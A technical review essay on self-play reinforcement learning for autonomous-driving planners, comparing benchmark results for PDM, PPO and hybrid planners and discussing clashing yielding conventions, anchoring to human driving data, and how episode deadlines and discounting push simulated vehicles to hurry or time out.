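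In traffic made up of IDM cars, the rule-based planner PDM scores 63.91 on random scenes and 24.11 on interactive ones. The score of a policy trained by self-play with PPO drops much less, from 58.11 to 45.08, averaged over three training runs. A low score can mean that a planner crashes or that it never arrives, so the table lists these outcomes separately. The PPO outcomes appear to come from a single run, with scores of 59.86 on random scenes and 47.79 on interactive ones.

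| Planner and scenes | Goal reached | At-fault collision | Off-road | Other ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDM, random | 67.7% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.8% |
| PDM, interactive | 24.8% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 72.8% |
| PPO, random | 92.2% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 6.2% |
| PPO, interactive | 80.2% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 15.4% |

The last column is the remainder, made up of timeouts and collisions that were not the tested car's fault. Those collisions are included because any collision ends the drive.

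On interactive scenes, PDM's at-fault collisions rise only from 12 to 17 per 1,000 scenes, a difference that could be chance, but it reaches its goals far less often. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to situations that require active negotiation, but PDM also can't change lanes. It considers 15 ways of driving along its current lane, checks each against a four-second prediction and picks the best. The interactivity score favours scenes in which the car has to turn or change lanes, so PDM may fail many of them because it can't perform the necessary manoeuvre, whatever the other drivers do.

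A similar pattern appears on InterPlan, the benchmark of altered nuPlan scenes. PDM scores 41.68 there, while SPDM, an extension that adds candidate paths in the other lanes along the route, scores 63.66. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), who presented SPDM in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, credit the improvement to better candidate paths rather than better predictions of other drivers.

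The PPO policy can change lanes, so its results are more informative about coordination. Its at-fault collisions rise from 14 to 40 per 1,000 scenes. That increase is too large to put down to chance, but it accounts for only 2.6 of the 12 percentage points by which the policy's success rate falls. About a third of the drop in its score comes from poorer lane alignment in its successful drives.

Many of the PPO policy's collisions seem to have been avoidable. Distelzweig and colleagues also tested a hybrid that uses PDM whenever PDM finds an acceptable path. Otherwise, it simulates each of the PPO policy's eight most likely actions for one second and chooses the best. On the interactive scenes with IDM traffic, the hybrid caused collisions in only 0.8% of scenes and still reached 76.7% of its goals.

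Traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) removes part of the coordination problem, because IDM cars don't negotiate who goes first. The tested car's score changes when a different model controls the other cars.

BehaviorBench has no stop signs and, like the 2025 simulation, no traffic lights. Some of its scenes could therefore be harder to coordinate than the originals, but nobody has reported how many.

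### Whether val14 tests interaction

The best-known planning benchmark, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes called val14, may include very little coordination. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that a planner can solve most of it by following the lane and checking for collisions. PDM does little more than that and scores 92.13, well ahead of a learned planner called DiffusionPlanner at 82.80. Even TerraZero scores only about two points higher than PDM, at 94.19, so negotiating well can add very little to a planner's score.

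The self-play PPO policy scores only 67.24 on val14. It loses the most points on comfort and on keeping a safe time gap. It makes adequate progress in 99.11% of scenes, the same share as PDM, so PDM's inability to change lanes doesn't put it at a disadvantage in getting through traffic on these scenes.

Distelzweig and colleagues (2025) tested several planners designed to combine prediction with planning, and found that they did no better when given the true future movements of the ten nearest road users instead of their own predictions. In reactive traffic, these movements included how the IDM cars would respond to the plan.

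One explanation is that val14 rarely requires a planner to anticipate what others will do. Another is that these planners use the information they have poorly. In one scene, the planner DTPP hit a pedestrian when given perfect predictions but avoided the pedestrian when using its own inaccurate ones. An easy benchmark can't explain that collision, so the experiment is stronger evidence about the planners than about val14.

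Low interaction isn't necessarily a flaw in a benchmark meant to measure everyday driving. If 3% of Val14's 1,118 scenes (about 34) contained a real interaction, a planner that failed all of them would lose only about three points. The true number could be quite different because Val14 selects scenes by type.

InterPlan is harder, but its overall score can also be misleading. PPO scores 42.10 and PDM 41.68, a negligible difference on 80 scenes, but the two planners fail in different ways. PDM stays in its lane and gets stuck, scoring 100 for driving in the correct direction and 44.91 for progress along the route. PPO keeps moving, sometimes on the wrong side of the road, and scores 61.25 for direction and 69.62 for progress.

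## Policies that coordinate only with copies of themselves

In self-play, a policy learns to handle a junction by meeting copies of itself there. The reward depends on whether the vehicles get through safely, not on which goes first, so the policy can become very good at junctions with its copies and still crash into drivers who decide who goes first differently.

### How a convention forms

Suppose one training run produces a policy that gives way to the right at an unmarked crossing, and another produces a policy that gives way to the left. Under the 2025 rewards, the car that goes first earns 1.00 and the car that waits earns 0.82, so each policy averages 0.91 with its own copies. When a car from one run meets a car from the other, they either both wait and earn nothing or both go, crash and earn 0.25 each, depending on which car is on the right. The average over these two cases is about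 0.13.

Training does not expose this problem because all the copies run the same network and change together, so no car meets one with the opposite rule. The two rules earn the same reward, so chance early in training determines which one a run learns.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained agents in a simple traffic game. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, two conventions emerged, driving on the left and driving on the right. An agent did well among the agents it had trained with, but much worse when placed with nine agents from a run with the opposite convention. The paper calls two conventions incompatible if, when they are mixed, some agent would do better by behaving differently.

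Self-play avoids this weakness in chess and Go because, in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that is stable against itself is also safe against an unfamiliar opponent. Driving has many stable solutions, and a car has to use the same one as the other drivers.

A policy can also fail with drivers it did not train with for reasons unrelated to conventions about who goes first. For example, it may learn to follow too closely if its copies never brake suddenly. Cross-play, which *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes for cooperative games generally, helps to distinguish such failures from clashing conventions by pairing policies from separate training runs. These policies share an algorithm and a reward, so they should be about equally skilled, and a poor result suggests that their conventions clash.

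Vinitsky and colleagues tried this in 2022 with policies from five training runs. In each scene, a policy from one run controlled half the vehicles and a policy from another run controlled the rest. They found no sign of incompatible conventions. But their policy still missed more than a quarter of its goals, and they thought the problem might appear once policies became more capable. Repeating the experiment with current policies would show whether the problem has appeared.

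### Eight kinds of traffic

BehaviorBench, by Distelzweig and colleagues, tests planners among unfamiliar drivers by running each one on the same scenes in eight kinds of traffic. Four of these are IDM cars, replayed human drivers, copies of the self-play PPO policy, and SMART, a model that imitates recorded human traffic but reacts to other vehicles. The other four use a second self-play policy with adjustable driving styles, set to aggressive, normal, cautious or a mixture of the three.

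The table gives results on the 1,000 interactive scenes. The rule-based planner PDM is a useful comparison because it never trained with any of this traffic. The PPO scores are averages over three training runs.

| Surrounding traffic | PPO score | PPO at-fault collisions | PDM score | PDM at-fault collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of the PPO policy | 59.45 | 0.5% | 29.23 | 0.9% |
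| SMART | 47.23 | 4.6% | 30.44 | 1.0% |
| Aggressive | 46.47 | 3.6% | 20.76 | 3.4% |
| IDM | 45.08 | 4.0% | 24.11 | 1.7% |
| Normal | 42.57 | 5.0% | 14.02 | 4.4% |
| Mixture of styles | 42.57 | 5.0% | 12.69 | 5.8% |
| Cautious | 40.14 | 5.1% | 8.42 | 6.9% |
| Replayed humans | 37.07 | 21.2% | 20.68 | 3.1% |

The PPO policy scores 24% less with IDM cars than with copies of itself. That drop alone is weak evidence of overfitting, because PDM also scores 18% less with IDM cars than with PPO cars. PPO traffic seems to be easier in general, perhaps because PPO cars reach their goals quickly and the simulator then removes them.

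The collision results are stronger evidence. When the surrounding traffic changes from PPO to IDM, the PPO policy's at-fault collision rate rises eightfold, while PDM's rises from 9 scenes in 1,000 to 17, which could be chance. The contrast is sharper in SMART traffic, where the PPO policy's rate is 4.6% and PDM's is 1.0%. The results with the three driving styles are less informative because PDM collides with those cars about as often as the PPO policy does.

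More training didn't close the gap. Distelzweig and colleagues tested the PPO policy at intervals over 100 billion training steps, or about 317 years of driving. At-fault collisions with copies of itself stayed near zero throughout. Collisions with IDM cars were about ten times as frequent and didn't steadily decline. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane keeping, widened the gap. More training probably didn't help because the copies almost never crash into one another, so the policy has little left to learn from them about avoiding crashes.

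### Who gives way in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues directly studied which vehicle goes first. They constructed 63 conflicts at intersections and roundabouts on their map of Tartu, each between a vehicle on the main road and one on a side road behind a stop line. The same policy drove both vehicles, which would have collided if both had kept a constant speed.

There were no collisions, but the main-road vehicle, which has priority, gave way in 59% of the 63 cases and the side-road vehicle in 41%. With so few cases, this split is consistent with priority having no effect. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed only one outcome. The vehicles evidently used some other cue, such as position or speed, consistently enough to avoid each other.

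This happens because the reward has no penalty for crossing a stop line. It omits that penalty because the lines on this map mostly represent yield signs, where a driver needs to stop only when someone is coming. Sisask and colleagues would like to reward proper yielding but have not found a general way to compute whether a vehicle yielded.

A human driver on the main road would normally expect to go first. If such a driver replaced the main-road vehicle in the 59% of conflicts where the side-road vehicle went ahead, both vehicles could try to go first. The policy might still brake in time if the other car didn't slow down. The 63 tests don't show whether it would, because the same policy controlled both vehicles in every test.

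Some evidence comes from the policy's driving in CARLA, where Sisask and colleagues watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, the policy had no need to give way to anyone. In another 24%, it stopped for a vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy also got into standoffs while overtaking, when it and an oncoming car both braked and neither then made room. The researchers conclude that the policy relies too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

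### Anchoring self-play to human driving

A few examples of human behaviour may be enough to select the right convention, even if they are far too few to teach driving. In their traffic game, Lerer and Peysakhovich added a training term that rewarded agents for matching 20 recorded actions from the group they were about to join. These agents learned to drive on the correct side of the road. Agents that learned only by imitating the 20 actions performed poorly.

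In their 2026 study, Cornelisse and colleagues applied a similar idea to Waymo scenes. They first fitted a policy, called the anchor, to recorded human driving. They then froze it and trained a second policy by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the anchor:

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ · E[ Σₐ τ(a|o) · ln( τ(a|o) / π(a|o) ) ]

Training minimises L, θ denotes the network's parameters, and L_PPO is the ordinary PPO loss. Given an observation o, the anchor takes action a with probability τ(a|o), and the new policy takes it with probability π(a|o). The sum over actions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. E averages this divergence over the situations that the new policy reaches by its own driving, and λ, the strength of the penalty, is 0.075.

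Suppose the anchor waits at a certain junction 90% of the time and goes 10% of the time. If the new policy waits only 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 · ln 9 + 0.1 · ln(1/9) = 1.76, which adds 0.13 to the loss. If it waits 80% of the time, the divergence adds only 0.003. A weak penalty can therefore lead the policy to choose the anchor's convention over another that earns the same reward, while still letting it depart from the anchor to avoid a crash.

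That freedom matters because the anchor drives poorly. Trained on 30 minutes of data (200 nine-second recordings), it completed only 37% of drives among replayed traffic without a collision or off-road event. The table shows how policies trained with different anchors did on 10,000 unseen scenes with replayed traffic. A clean drive reaches the goal without a collision or off-road event.

| Human driving used | At-fault collision | Any collision | Off-road | Clean drives |
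| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the share of clean drives hardly changed because off-road events more than doubled. Some of those events may be artefacts. Replaying the human drivers' own movements, rounded to the actions available to the policy, took the car off-road in 1.2% of scenes, and a policy that drives where humans drive may be affected by the same map errors.

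The anchored policies also drive more like people. Thirty minutes of data raised their score on Waymo's realism scale for simulated traffic from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data did not raise it further. Recorded driving scores about 0.8 on this scale. *SPACeR* (Chang and Rangesh, 2026) anchors self-play to a large pretrained model of human traffic and reports a similar rise, from about 0.70 to 0.74.

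### Whether replayed drivers can reveal a broken convention

Replayed human drivers can't react, so a collision with one doesn't prove that the policy follows the wrong convention, even when the at-fault rule attributes the collision to the policy.

Anchored policies also have an advantage in replay that is unrelated to convention. The recorded traffic moved around a human-driven car, so it leaves a gap wherever that car was at each moment, and a car that keeps the human's pace is more likely to fit into it. At any given time, the anchored policy is on average 5.6 m ahead of or behind the human's position along the route, compared with 13.3 m for the unanchored one. The anchored policy takes 6.4 seconds on average to finish a drive, while the unanchored one takes 3.8.

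IDM cars do brake for a vehicle ahead, so they provide a partial check. On 200 scenes with many crossing paths, 30 minutes of human data reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% with replayed traffic, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% with IDM traffic, a drop that could be due to chance. The collision rate with IDM traffic was 3.6% with 3 hours of data and 2.2% with 30 hours. The share of clean drives with IDM traffic stayed at 89% with 30 minutes or 3 hours of data. Much of the improvement with replayed traffic may therefore come from matching the recording.

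Slower driving might also explain some of the improvement, but a test in BehaviorBench suggests that speed alone has little effect. Halving the speed limit in the normal-style policy's reward lowered its average speed by 2.2 m/s but reduced at-fault collisions with IDM cars only from 3.7% to 3.6%.

Tests with IDM traffic give stronger evidence that the original problem is real. In BehaviorBench, the plain PPO policy's at-fault rate rises from 0.5% with its copies to 4.0% with IDM cars, and an inability to brake can't explain the whole increase. But IDM cars don't follow human conventions at junctions either, so a crash with one shows that the policy depended on its copies to cooperate, but doesn't show that a human driver would have failed to do so.

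SMART is a closer substitute for human drivers because it learned from human driving and also reacts. The PPO policy's 4.6% at-fault rate with SMART is the best simulated evidence that the policy would have trouble with human drivers. However, SMART has faults, including leaving the road more often than any other planner in BehaviorBench.

The 21.2% at-fault rate with replayed humans deserves less weight, because the unanchored policy in the 2026 study had a rate of only 4.9% on its own set of difficult scenes. The two results come from different policies, scenes and rules for assigning fault. BehaviorBench counts every contact with a pedestrian or cyclist as the tested car's fault, along with some side impacts during lane changes.

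### Varying the rewards and the partners

Another remedy, reward randomisation, makes the copies less alike by giving each vehicle its own random reward weights, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did for Gigaflow. The network receives the weights of the vehicle it is driving but not those of the others, so as it approaches a junction it can't predict whether another car will drive cautiously or recklessly. A fixed rule about who goes first becomes unreliable, so the policy should learn to respond to what the other vehicle is doing.

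The method does produce variety. In the Tartu training, where the weight on collisions ranged from 0 to 1, about 19% of vehicle pairs would be expected to include a vehicle with a weight below 0.1, but these pairs accounted for 49% of collisions. Variety doesn't teach human rules, though, since the policy that ignored the stop lines in Tartu had trained with randomised rewards.

Gigaflow's very low rate of avoidable collisions with IDM cars suggests that randomisation can work, but Gigaflow also trained for over a trillion steps. Distelzweig and colleagues trained their adjustable policy for a tenth as many. In its normal style, it caused collisions in 3.7% of interactive scenes with IDM traffic, compared with 4.0% for the plain PPO policy, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two policies also control the car differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomisation,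 but it does show that randomisation didn't remove the problem with that much training.

Training can also include partners that aren't copies of the policy. In *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (2020), a policy learned to merge among rule-based drivers and earlier versions of itself, and successful merges rose from 63% to 98%. *DriveZero* (2026) compares two policies trained among IDM and replayed cars. One controlled only its own car, while the other also drove up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. Adding these copies to the mixed traffic brought no consistent benefit. The two policies had similar average results, even though the self-play policy trained for twice as many updates.

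Replacing all the copies with replayed human drivers creates another problem, because the policy adapts to partners that never respond. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies this way. Their at-fault rates were 0.2 to 0.3% with replayed traffic, but 0.8 to 1.2% when copies of the policy drove every vehicle.

Another approach, from research on cooperative games, is to avoid arbitrary conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) assumes that the strangers a policy meets have also trained for meeting strangers. That assumption doesn't suit human drivers, who already have conventions and won't give them up. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds that agents without a convention may have nothing to coordinate on. Its method lets agents read each other's attention and settle on a choice during play.

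### Checking actions before taking them

BehaviorBench's hybrid of PDM and PPO leaves the self-play PPO policy unchanged but checks its actions before using them. PDM drives unless all its proposals would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress. In that case, the hybrid simulates each of the PPO policy's likely actions for one second and then chooses among them. When evaluating both PDM's proposals and the PPO policy's actions, it assumes that every other vehicle keeps its current velocity.

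On interactive scenes, the hybrid scores 57.10 with IDM traffic, 62.90 with SMART and 52.37 with replayed humans, 12 to 16 points more than the PPO policy alone. At-fault collisions fall by half with SMART, to 2.3%, and by nearly half with replayed humans, to 11.5%. With cautious traffic, however, the hybrid scores 39.10, slightly below the PPO policy's 40.14.

The hybrid scores higher because it has fewer collisions and drives more smoothly and closer to the middle of the lane, but with IDM cars it reaches slightly fewer goals than the PPO policy. The one-second check can reject an action that is about to cause a crash, but it contains no information about who has priority. It therefore prevents some of the crashes that a wrong convention would cause, without correcting the convention.

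### Tests with human drivers

None of these experiments put a live human driver in the other car. Cornelisse and colleagues call it an open question how far their results apply to real roads. Sisask and colleagues intend to deploy a policy in Tartu but consider its collision and off-road rates too high. Chang and Rangesh use their anchored agents as traffic for testing other systems in simulation.

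Companies have begun to use self-play for vehicles meant for public roads. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a lorry-driving system this way, with a separate safety layer that checks the planned paths. The company reports that the system learned to yield and to wait for a clearer gap without being explicitly programmed to, but it gives no measurements of how human drivers respond. Such measurements matter because vehicles in the Tartu conflicts also yielded without being told to, and more often than not the vehicle that yielded had priority.

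In a first test, a person in a driving simulator, rather than on a public road, could meet the policy at the same 63 junctions, once from the main road and once from the side road. Researchers could count the collisions and standoffs and compare them with those between two people. The person could react by slowing down, which a replayed driver can't do, and would have human expectations about who goes first, which an IDM car lacks.

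## Distant goals and the episode deadline

Every scene in the 2025 test ends after nine seconds, so a vehicle has 91 steps to reach its goal, whatever the distance. Cornelisse and colleagues argue that this makes distant goals dangerous. Giving way takes time, so vehicles with far to go try to squeeze past others and through narrow lanes, and they collide or leave the road more often than vehicles with nearby goals.

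The paper calls the 91 steps a "finite horizon", a term with several meanings in this field. Here it means an episode deadline, when the simulation stops and any vehicle that hasn't arrived has failed. It does not mean planner lookahead, which is how many seconds ahead a planner predicts before it acts. A later deadline would give the 2025 policy more time to drive but would not help it predict further ahead.

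### What the rewards encourage

Cornelisse and colleagues don't calculate how strong the incentive to hurry is, but their published rewards are enough for an estimate. If N is the expected number of 0.75 penalties on the way, and discounting is ignored, forcing a way through beats missing the goal when

1.0 − 0.75N > 0, or N < 1.33

N is the number of penalties, which may differ from the number of accidents. The paper's text describes one penalty per collision or off-road event, but the formula gives the reward for a single step. If the code applies the penalty at every step of contact, a scrape lasting 0.2 seconds subtracts 1.5 from the reward, more than reaching the goal adds.

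The estimate also depends on what happens after a crash. If a crash removed the vehicle, the vehicle would miss the goal as well as incur the penalty. Forcing a way through would then increase the expected reward only if the chance of a crash was below 1/1.75, or 57%.

Discounting gives a policy a reason to hurry even when there is plenty of time. At a discount factor of 0.99, waiting five seconds (50 steps) multiplies the value of the goal by 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605, a loss of about 39%. Suppose a vehicle reaches a tight gap with four seconds of driving left beyond it. The goal is worth 0.67 if the vehicle goes now and 0.40 if it waits five seconds. The difference of 0.26 is enough to offset a 35% chance of one 0.75 penalty.

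If waiting would make the vehicle miss the deadline, waiting is worth nothing, and the acceptable chance of a penalty rises to 89%. But even without a deadline, a vehicle would gain by accepting a one-in-three chance of a collision to save five seconds. Some of the squeezing that Cornelisse and colleagues attribute to the deadline may therefore come from the discount factor.

### The Queue of Cars

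*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) uses a small driving problem to show how the best action depends on the time left. A car is stuck in a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. At each step it can wait, which moves it forward one slot with probability 0.5, or overtake, which moves it forward with probability 0.8 but has a 0.1 chance of a collision that ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

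For each action, the table gives the probability that the car reaches the exit if it takes that action now and the best action at every later step. These values follow from the published probabilities, without discounting.

| Slots to the exit | Steps left | Wait now | Overtake now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.770 | 0.784 |
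| 2 | 4 | 0.867 | 0.838 |

When the car is one slot from the exit, a single step gets it there with probability 0.8 if it overtakes and 0.5 if it waits. With one step left, it should therefore overtake. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if waiting fails, which gives a success probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Overtaking first gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, since the car stays where it is 10% of the time and can try again.

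For a car two slots from the exit, waiting is the better choice only when at least four steps remain. With three steps left, that car should overtake, while a car one slot away should wait. The road and the risks are the same for both, so the greater distance alone makes overtaking worth the danger. This is a small example of the mechanism that Cornelisse and colleagues propose.

### A policy without a clock

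The 2025 policy can't follow this table, because it has no memory and no clock. If a vehicle faces the same situation two seconds and eight seconds into a scene, the policy gives each action the same probability, so it cannot become more reckless just because time is running out.

The policy can still learn to hurry whenever the goal is far away. When the goal is 150 m along the road, there is almost never time to spare. In training, episodes in which the vehicle waited at that distance often ended without the goal reward, so PPO makes waiting there less likely.

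Distance to the goal is a poor guide to the time remaining, though. A vehicle 20 m from its goal may have just started a short trip with seven seconds left, or may be finishing a long one with one second left. Its speed gives some indication, as does a drop in traffic, because vehicles disappear when they arrive. When these clues aren't enough, the policy has to compromise between the possibilities.

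In the Queue of Cars, such a compromise can more than double a car's crashes while barely changing how often it reaches the exit. Suppose every trip starts one slot from the exit with two steps left. A car with a clock waits first and overtakes only if it is still in the queue. It reaches the exit 90% of the time and crashes 5% of the time. A car without a clock has to choose between waiting and overtaking with the same probabilities at both steps. Its best policy is to always overtake, which gets it to the exit 88% of the time and makes it crash 11% of the time.

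When Pardo and colleagues trained PPO on the full nine-slot problem, the version that received the remaining time as an input learned to adapt to how much time was left. The standard version learned worse strategies, which varied with the random seed.

The 2025 policy has no clock, which changes what the deadline explanation predicts. If vehicles hurried because the deadline was close, crashes in scenes with distant goals would cluster in the last few seconds. Crashes should also occur early, when the distance is greatest, if vehicles hurry because the goal is far away. Collision times would help distinguish these explanations, but the 2025 paper doesn't report them.

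### What the training code does at step 91

The deadline affects training only through how the code handles it. PPO judges whether an action turned out better than expected by using a second output of the network, the critic, which predicts the reward still to come. In the simplest version, training moves the critic's prediction towards the reward just received plus 0.99 times its prediction for the next moment. The scene has no next moment at step 91, so the code has to use another value in place of that next prediction.

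Suppose a vehicle is two seconds of clear road from its goal when the scene ends, and the critic is accurate.

| Treatment of the cut-off | Value of what comes next |
| --- | --- |
| Count it as a real ending | 0 |
| Estimate the value beyond it | 0.82, because the goal is 20 steps away |
| Miss the restart and continue into the next scene | Whatever the new scene offers, such as 0.55 if its goal is six seconds away |

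A vehicle that misses the deadline loses the whole reward for reaching the goal only under the first treatment. Under the second, arriving two seconds late reduces the return only by two seconds of discounting, so the deadline adds no reason to hurry. The third credits the vehicle's last actions with the expected return from an unrelated scene.

PufferDrive had the third problem. A contributor, tlt18 (2025), reported in December that the simulator restarted scenes at step 91 without signalling this to the learning program. The restart happened inside the simulation step, so the next observation already came from the new scene. The simulator did signal an ending when it loaded new maps, by default every 910 steps, so at those settings about nine in ten cut-offs were not signalled.

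The contributor's fix signals each restart. It also estimates the lost future value from the critic's prediction one step earlier and adds that estimate to the final reward. tlt18 reported that a validation experiment showed faster training, a higher completion rate and fewer sudden jumps in the training losses. Eugene Vinitsky, a co-author of the 2025 study, agreed that signalling the restarts was correct, and was still testing the fix on CARLA maps in early January 2026.

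This fault doesn't explain the 2025 results, because that policy was trained in GPUDrive, and Cornelisse and colleagues don't specify how their code treated the cut-off. The fault may have affected policies trained in PufferDrive, depending on the version. A wrong value at the cut-off also affects how earlier actions are judged. With the settings published for the 2025 policy, an error at the last step has 54% of its full weight in judging an action one second earlier, and 16% in judging an action three seconds earlier.

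### Showing the time or looking past the cut-off

The right treatment depends on why the deadline exists. If the deadline is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues recommend treating it as a real ending and giving the policy the remaining time as an input. If it exists only to restart the simulation and vary the training, they recommend estimating the value of continuing past it.

One experiment compared three agents on a small grid with two goals, which gave rewards of 50 and 20. Each move reduced the total reward by 1, and each episode lasted three steps. The agent that wasn't told the remaining time always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. The agent that was told the remaining time stayed put when both goals were out of reach. The agent trained with estimates of the reward available after the cut-off headed for the more valuable goal, however far away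 it was.

The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, a widely used interface between simulators and learning programs. Its *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that a time limit the agent cannot observe should restart the environment without counting as a true ending, so the learning program should still count the value expected after the cut-off. The foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the corresponding code, which sets the future value to zero only when the task itself has ended.

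The 2025 deadline fits both descriptions. It is part of the test because a late arrival counts as a failure, but nine seconds is just the length of a Waymo recording, and no real trip ends there. A policy needs to know how much time is left to maximise its benchmark score, but driving sensibly after the ninth second requires training that accounts for what happens beyond the cut-off.

But an agent with a clock can learn to take more risks as time runs out, as Pardo and colleagues note. In their tests on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, the agent with a clock learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain distance. A car with a clock might similarly wait for six seconds and then force its way through. By contrast, a Hopper agent trained in 200-step episodes, with value estimates that included rewards expected after the cut-off, kept hopping for at least a million steps.

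### Separating the deadline from the distance

Vehicles with distant goals drive faster, but even at the same speed and without a deadline they should crash more often because they travel farther. If a vehicle had a 0.005% chance of crashing per metre, its risk would be 0.15% over 30 m and 0.75% over 150 m. Cornelisse and colleagues describe in words how crash rates differ between near and distant goals, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of the deadline.

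The direct test would be to change the deadline and keep the scenes the same, but the 2025 paper reports no run with a longer deadline. Giving the trained policy more time in testing wouldn't be enough. Without a clock, the policy would drive exactly as before until step 91 and have the same collisions up to then. The extra time could only turn some timeouts into late arrivals or late crashes.

Researchers would instead have to train separate policies with episodes of, say, 91 and 182 steps, then compare their crashes in the first nine seconds of the same scenes. They could repeat both training runs with a discount factor of 0.999, at which a five-second wait reduces the goal's value by only 5%, to see how much of the hurry comes from discounting. The deadline is easy to change in PufferDrive. Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive simulator guide*, from the group that develops the simulator, recommends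 91 steps for one recorded goal and 200 or more for a series of goals.

Nine seconds was enough for the human driver, but it leaves almost no slack for a vehicle driving at the same pace. The 2 m goal radius saves only 0.2 seconds at 10 m/s. If the human averaged 10 m/s over 90 m, a vehicle that stops for three seconds to let someone pass has to average 15 m/s for the remaining six. The human may never have had to stop there, because the recorded traffic left gaps that the simulated traffic doesn't.

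However, self-play policies often drive much faster than people. The policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained in 2026 without human data finished its drives in 3.8 seconds on average. Some vehicles with distant goals may still have had no time to spare, and this is not the same policy as the one from 2025. Even so, the deadline is unlikely to be the main reason the vehicles drive so fast, since most of them finish five seconds before it.

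A generous deadline does not ensure that vehicles arrive either. In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained three policies by self-play in CARLA's synthetic towns and tested them on Waymo scenes with a limit of 60 seconds instead of nine. One policy, Alberti, received simple rendered camera views, and the other two received lists of numbers.

| Policy | Goal reached | At-fault collision | Off-road |
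| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alberti, from camera views | 85.8% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| From numbers, full information | 71.8% | 1.5% | 6.7% |
| From numbers, without details a camera can't supply | 58.5% | 2.9% | 14.3% |

At least 12% of Alberti's vehicles missed their goals without causing a collision or leaving the road, even though they had more than six times as long as the human driver. Traffic doesn't explain most of these failures either. When Yin and colleagues removed half of the road users, Alberti's success rate rose only to 88.1%. Some of the goals may be unreachable because of map errors, and the policies had not trained on Waymo's roads. The results show that a vehicle can get stuck for reasons that more time won't fix, but they don't show whether the 2025 policy would crash less with a later deadline.

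### Policies that wait too long

*CounterPlay*, published in September 2026, reports the opposite failure under the same deadline. It starts from a self-play policy with an adjustable driving style, trained for 100 billion steps. The researchers tested this policy at the normal setting on BehaviorBench's 1,000 interactive and 1,000 random scenes, running each scene with all eight kinds of traffic, for a total of 8,000 drives per set.

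| Outcome | Interactive scenes | Random scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed | 68.4% | 75.6% |
| Timeout | 23.1% | 18.5% |
| At-fault collision | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| Other collision | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| Off-road | 0.2% | 2.2% |

Timeouts account for about three-quarters of the failures in both sets, or roughly 1,850 interactive and 1,480 random drives. *CounterPlay* illustrates two timeouts, both involving long hesitation. The car nearly stops among other self-play vehicles in one and barely moves before a right turn in the other.

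The paper reports how many episodes timed out but not why, and slow driving may explain many of the timeouts. Switching the same policy to its aggressive setting, without further training, raised the interactive score from 58.5 to 69.9, while at-fault collisions rose only from 3.75% to 4.38%. At the normal setting, the policy also scored higher among aggressive cars (about 68) than among cautious or IDM cars (about 49). A car stuck behind a slow driver can miss the deadline even when no one disputes who goes first.

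The interactivity score used to choose the interactive scenes also favours distant goals, so the extra timeouts in those scenes could come from difficult encounters or from the distance to the goal. The timeout rate is also high on random scenes, which suggests that difficult encounters are not the only cause.

A missing clock is also probably not the whole explanation. This policy has a memory, so it could in principle learn to track how long a scene has lasted, yet it still ran out of time in about a fifth of its drives. Its incentives differ from the 2025 policy's, because in these experiments a vehicle that crashes disappears and can no longer reach the goal.

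Whether a timeout is bad driving depends on what the car was waiting for. A driver who waits six seconds for a safe gap in heavy traffic may be doing the right thing. If that wait makes the car miss the deadline, Distelzweig and colleagues score the drive zero, the same as an at-fault crash. When waiting would make it late, a planner tuned to this score cannot lower its score by forcing its way through.

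### Giving vehicles new goals

The deadline matters less in open-ended episodes, where a vehicle doesn't have just one goal to reach. In the training run for Alberti, a vehicle gets a new goal as soon as it reaches its current one, and keeps driving. Episodes last up to 1,280 steps, or 128 seconds, and a vehicle that collides, leaves the road or runs a red light stops where it is until the episode ends.

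Under these rules, a policy loses much less by waiting than by crashing. The discount factor is 0.999, so a five-second wait reduces the value of all future goals by about 5%, while a crash forfeits them entirely. Forcing a way through to save five seconds is worthwhile only if the chance of crashing is below about 5%, and the additional collision penalty lowers that limit further. In the earlier single-goal example, the acceptable chance of crashing was 35% with time to spare and 89% without.

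The higher discount factor is important because it preserves more of the value of distant goals. A goal ten seconds away keeps 90% of its full value at a discount factor of 0.999 but only 37% at 0.99, where a vehicle would gain little reward by protecting its later goals.

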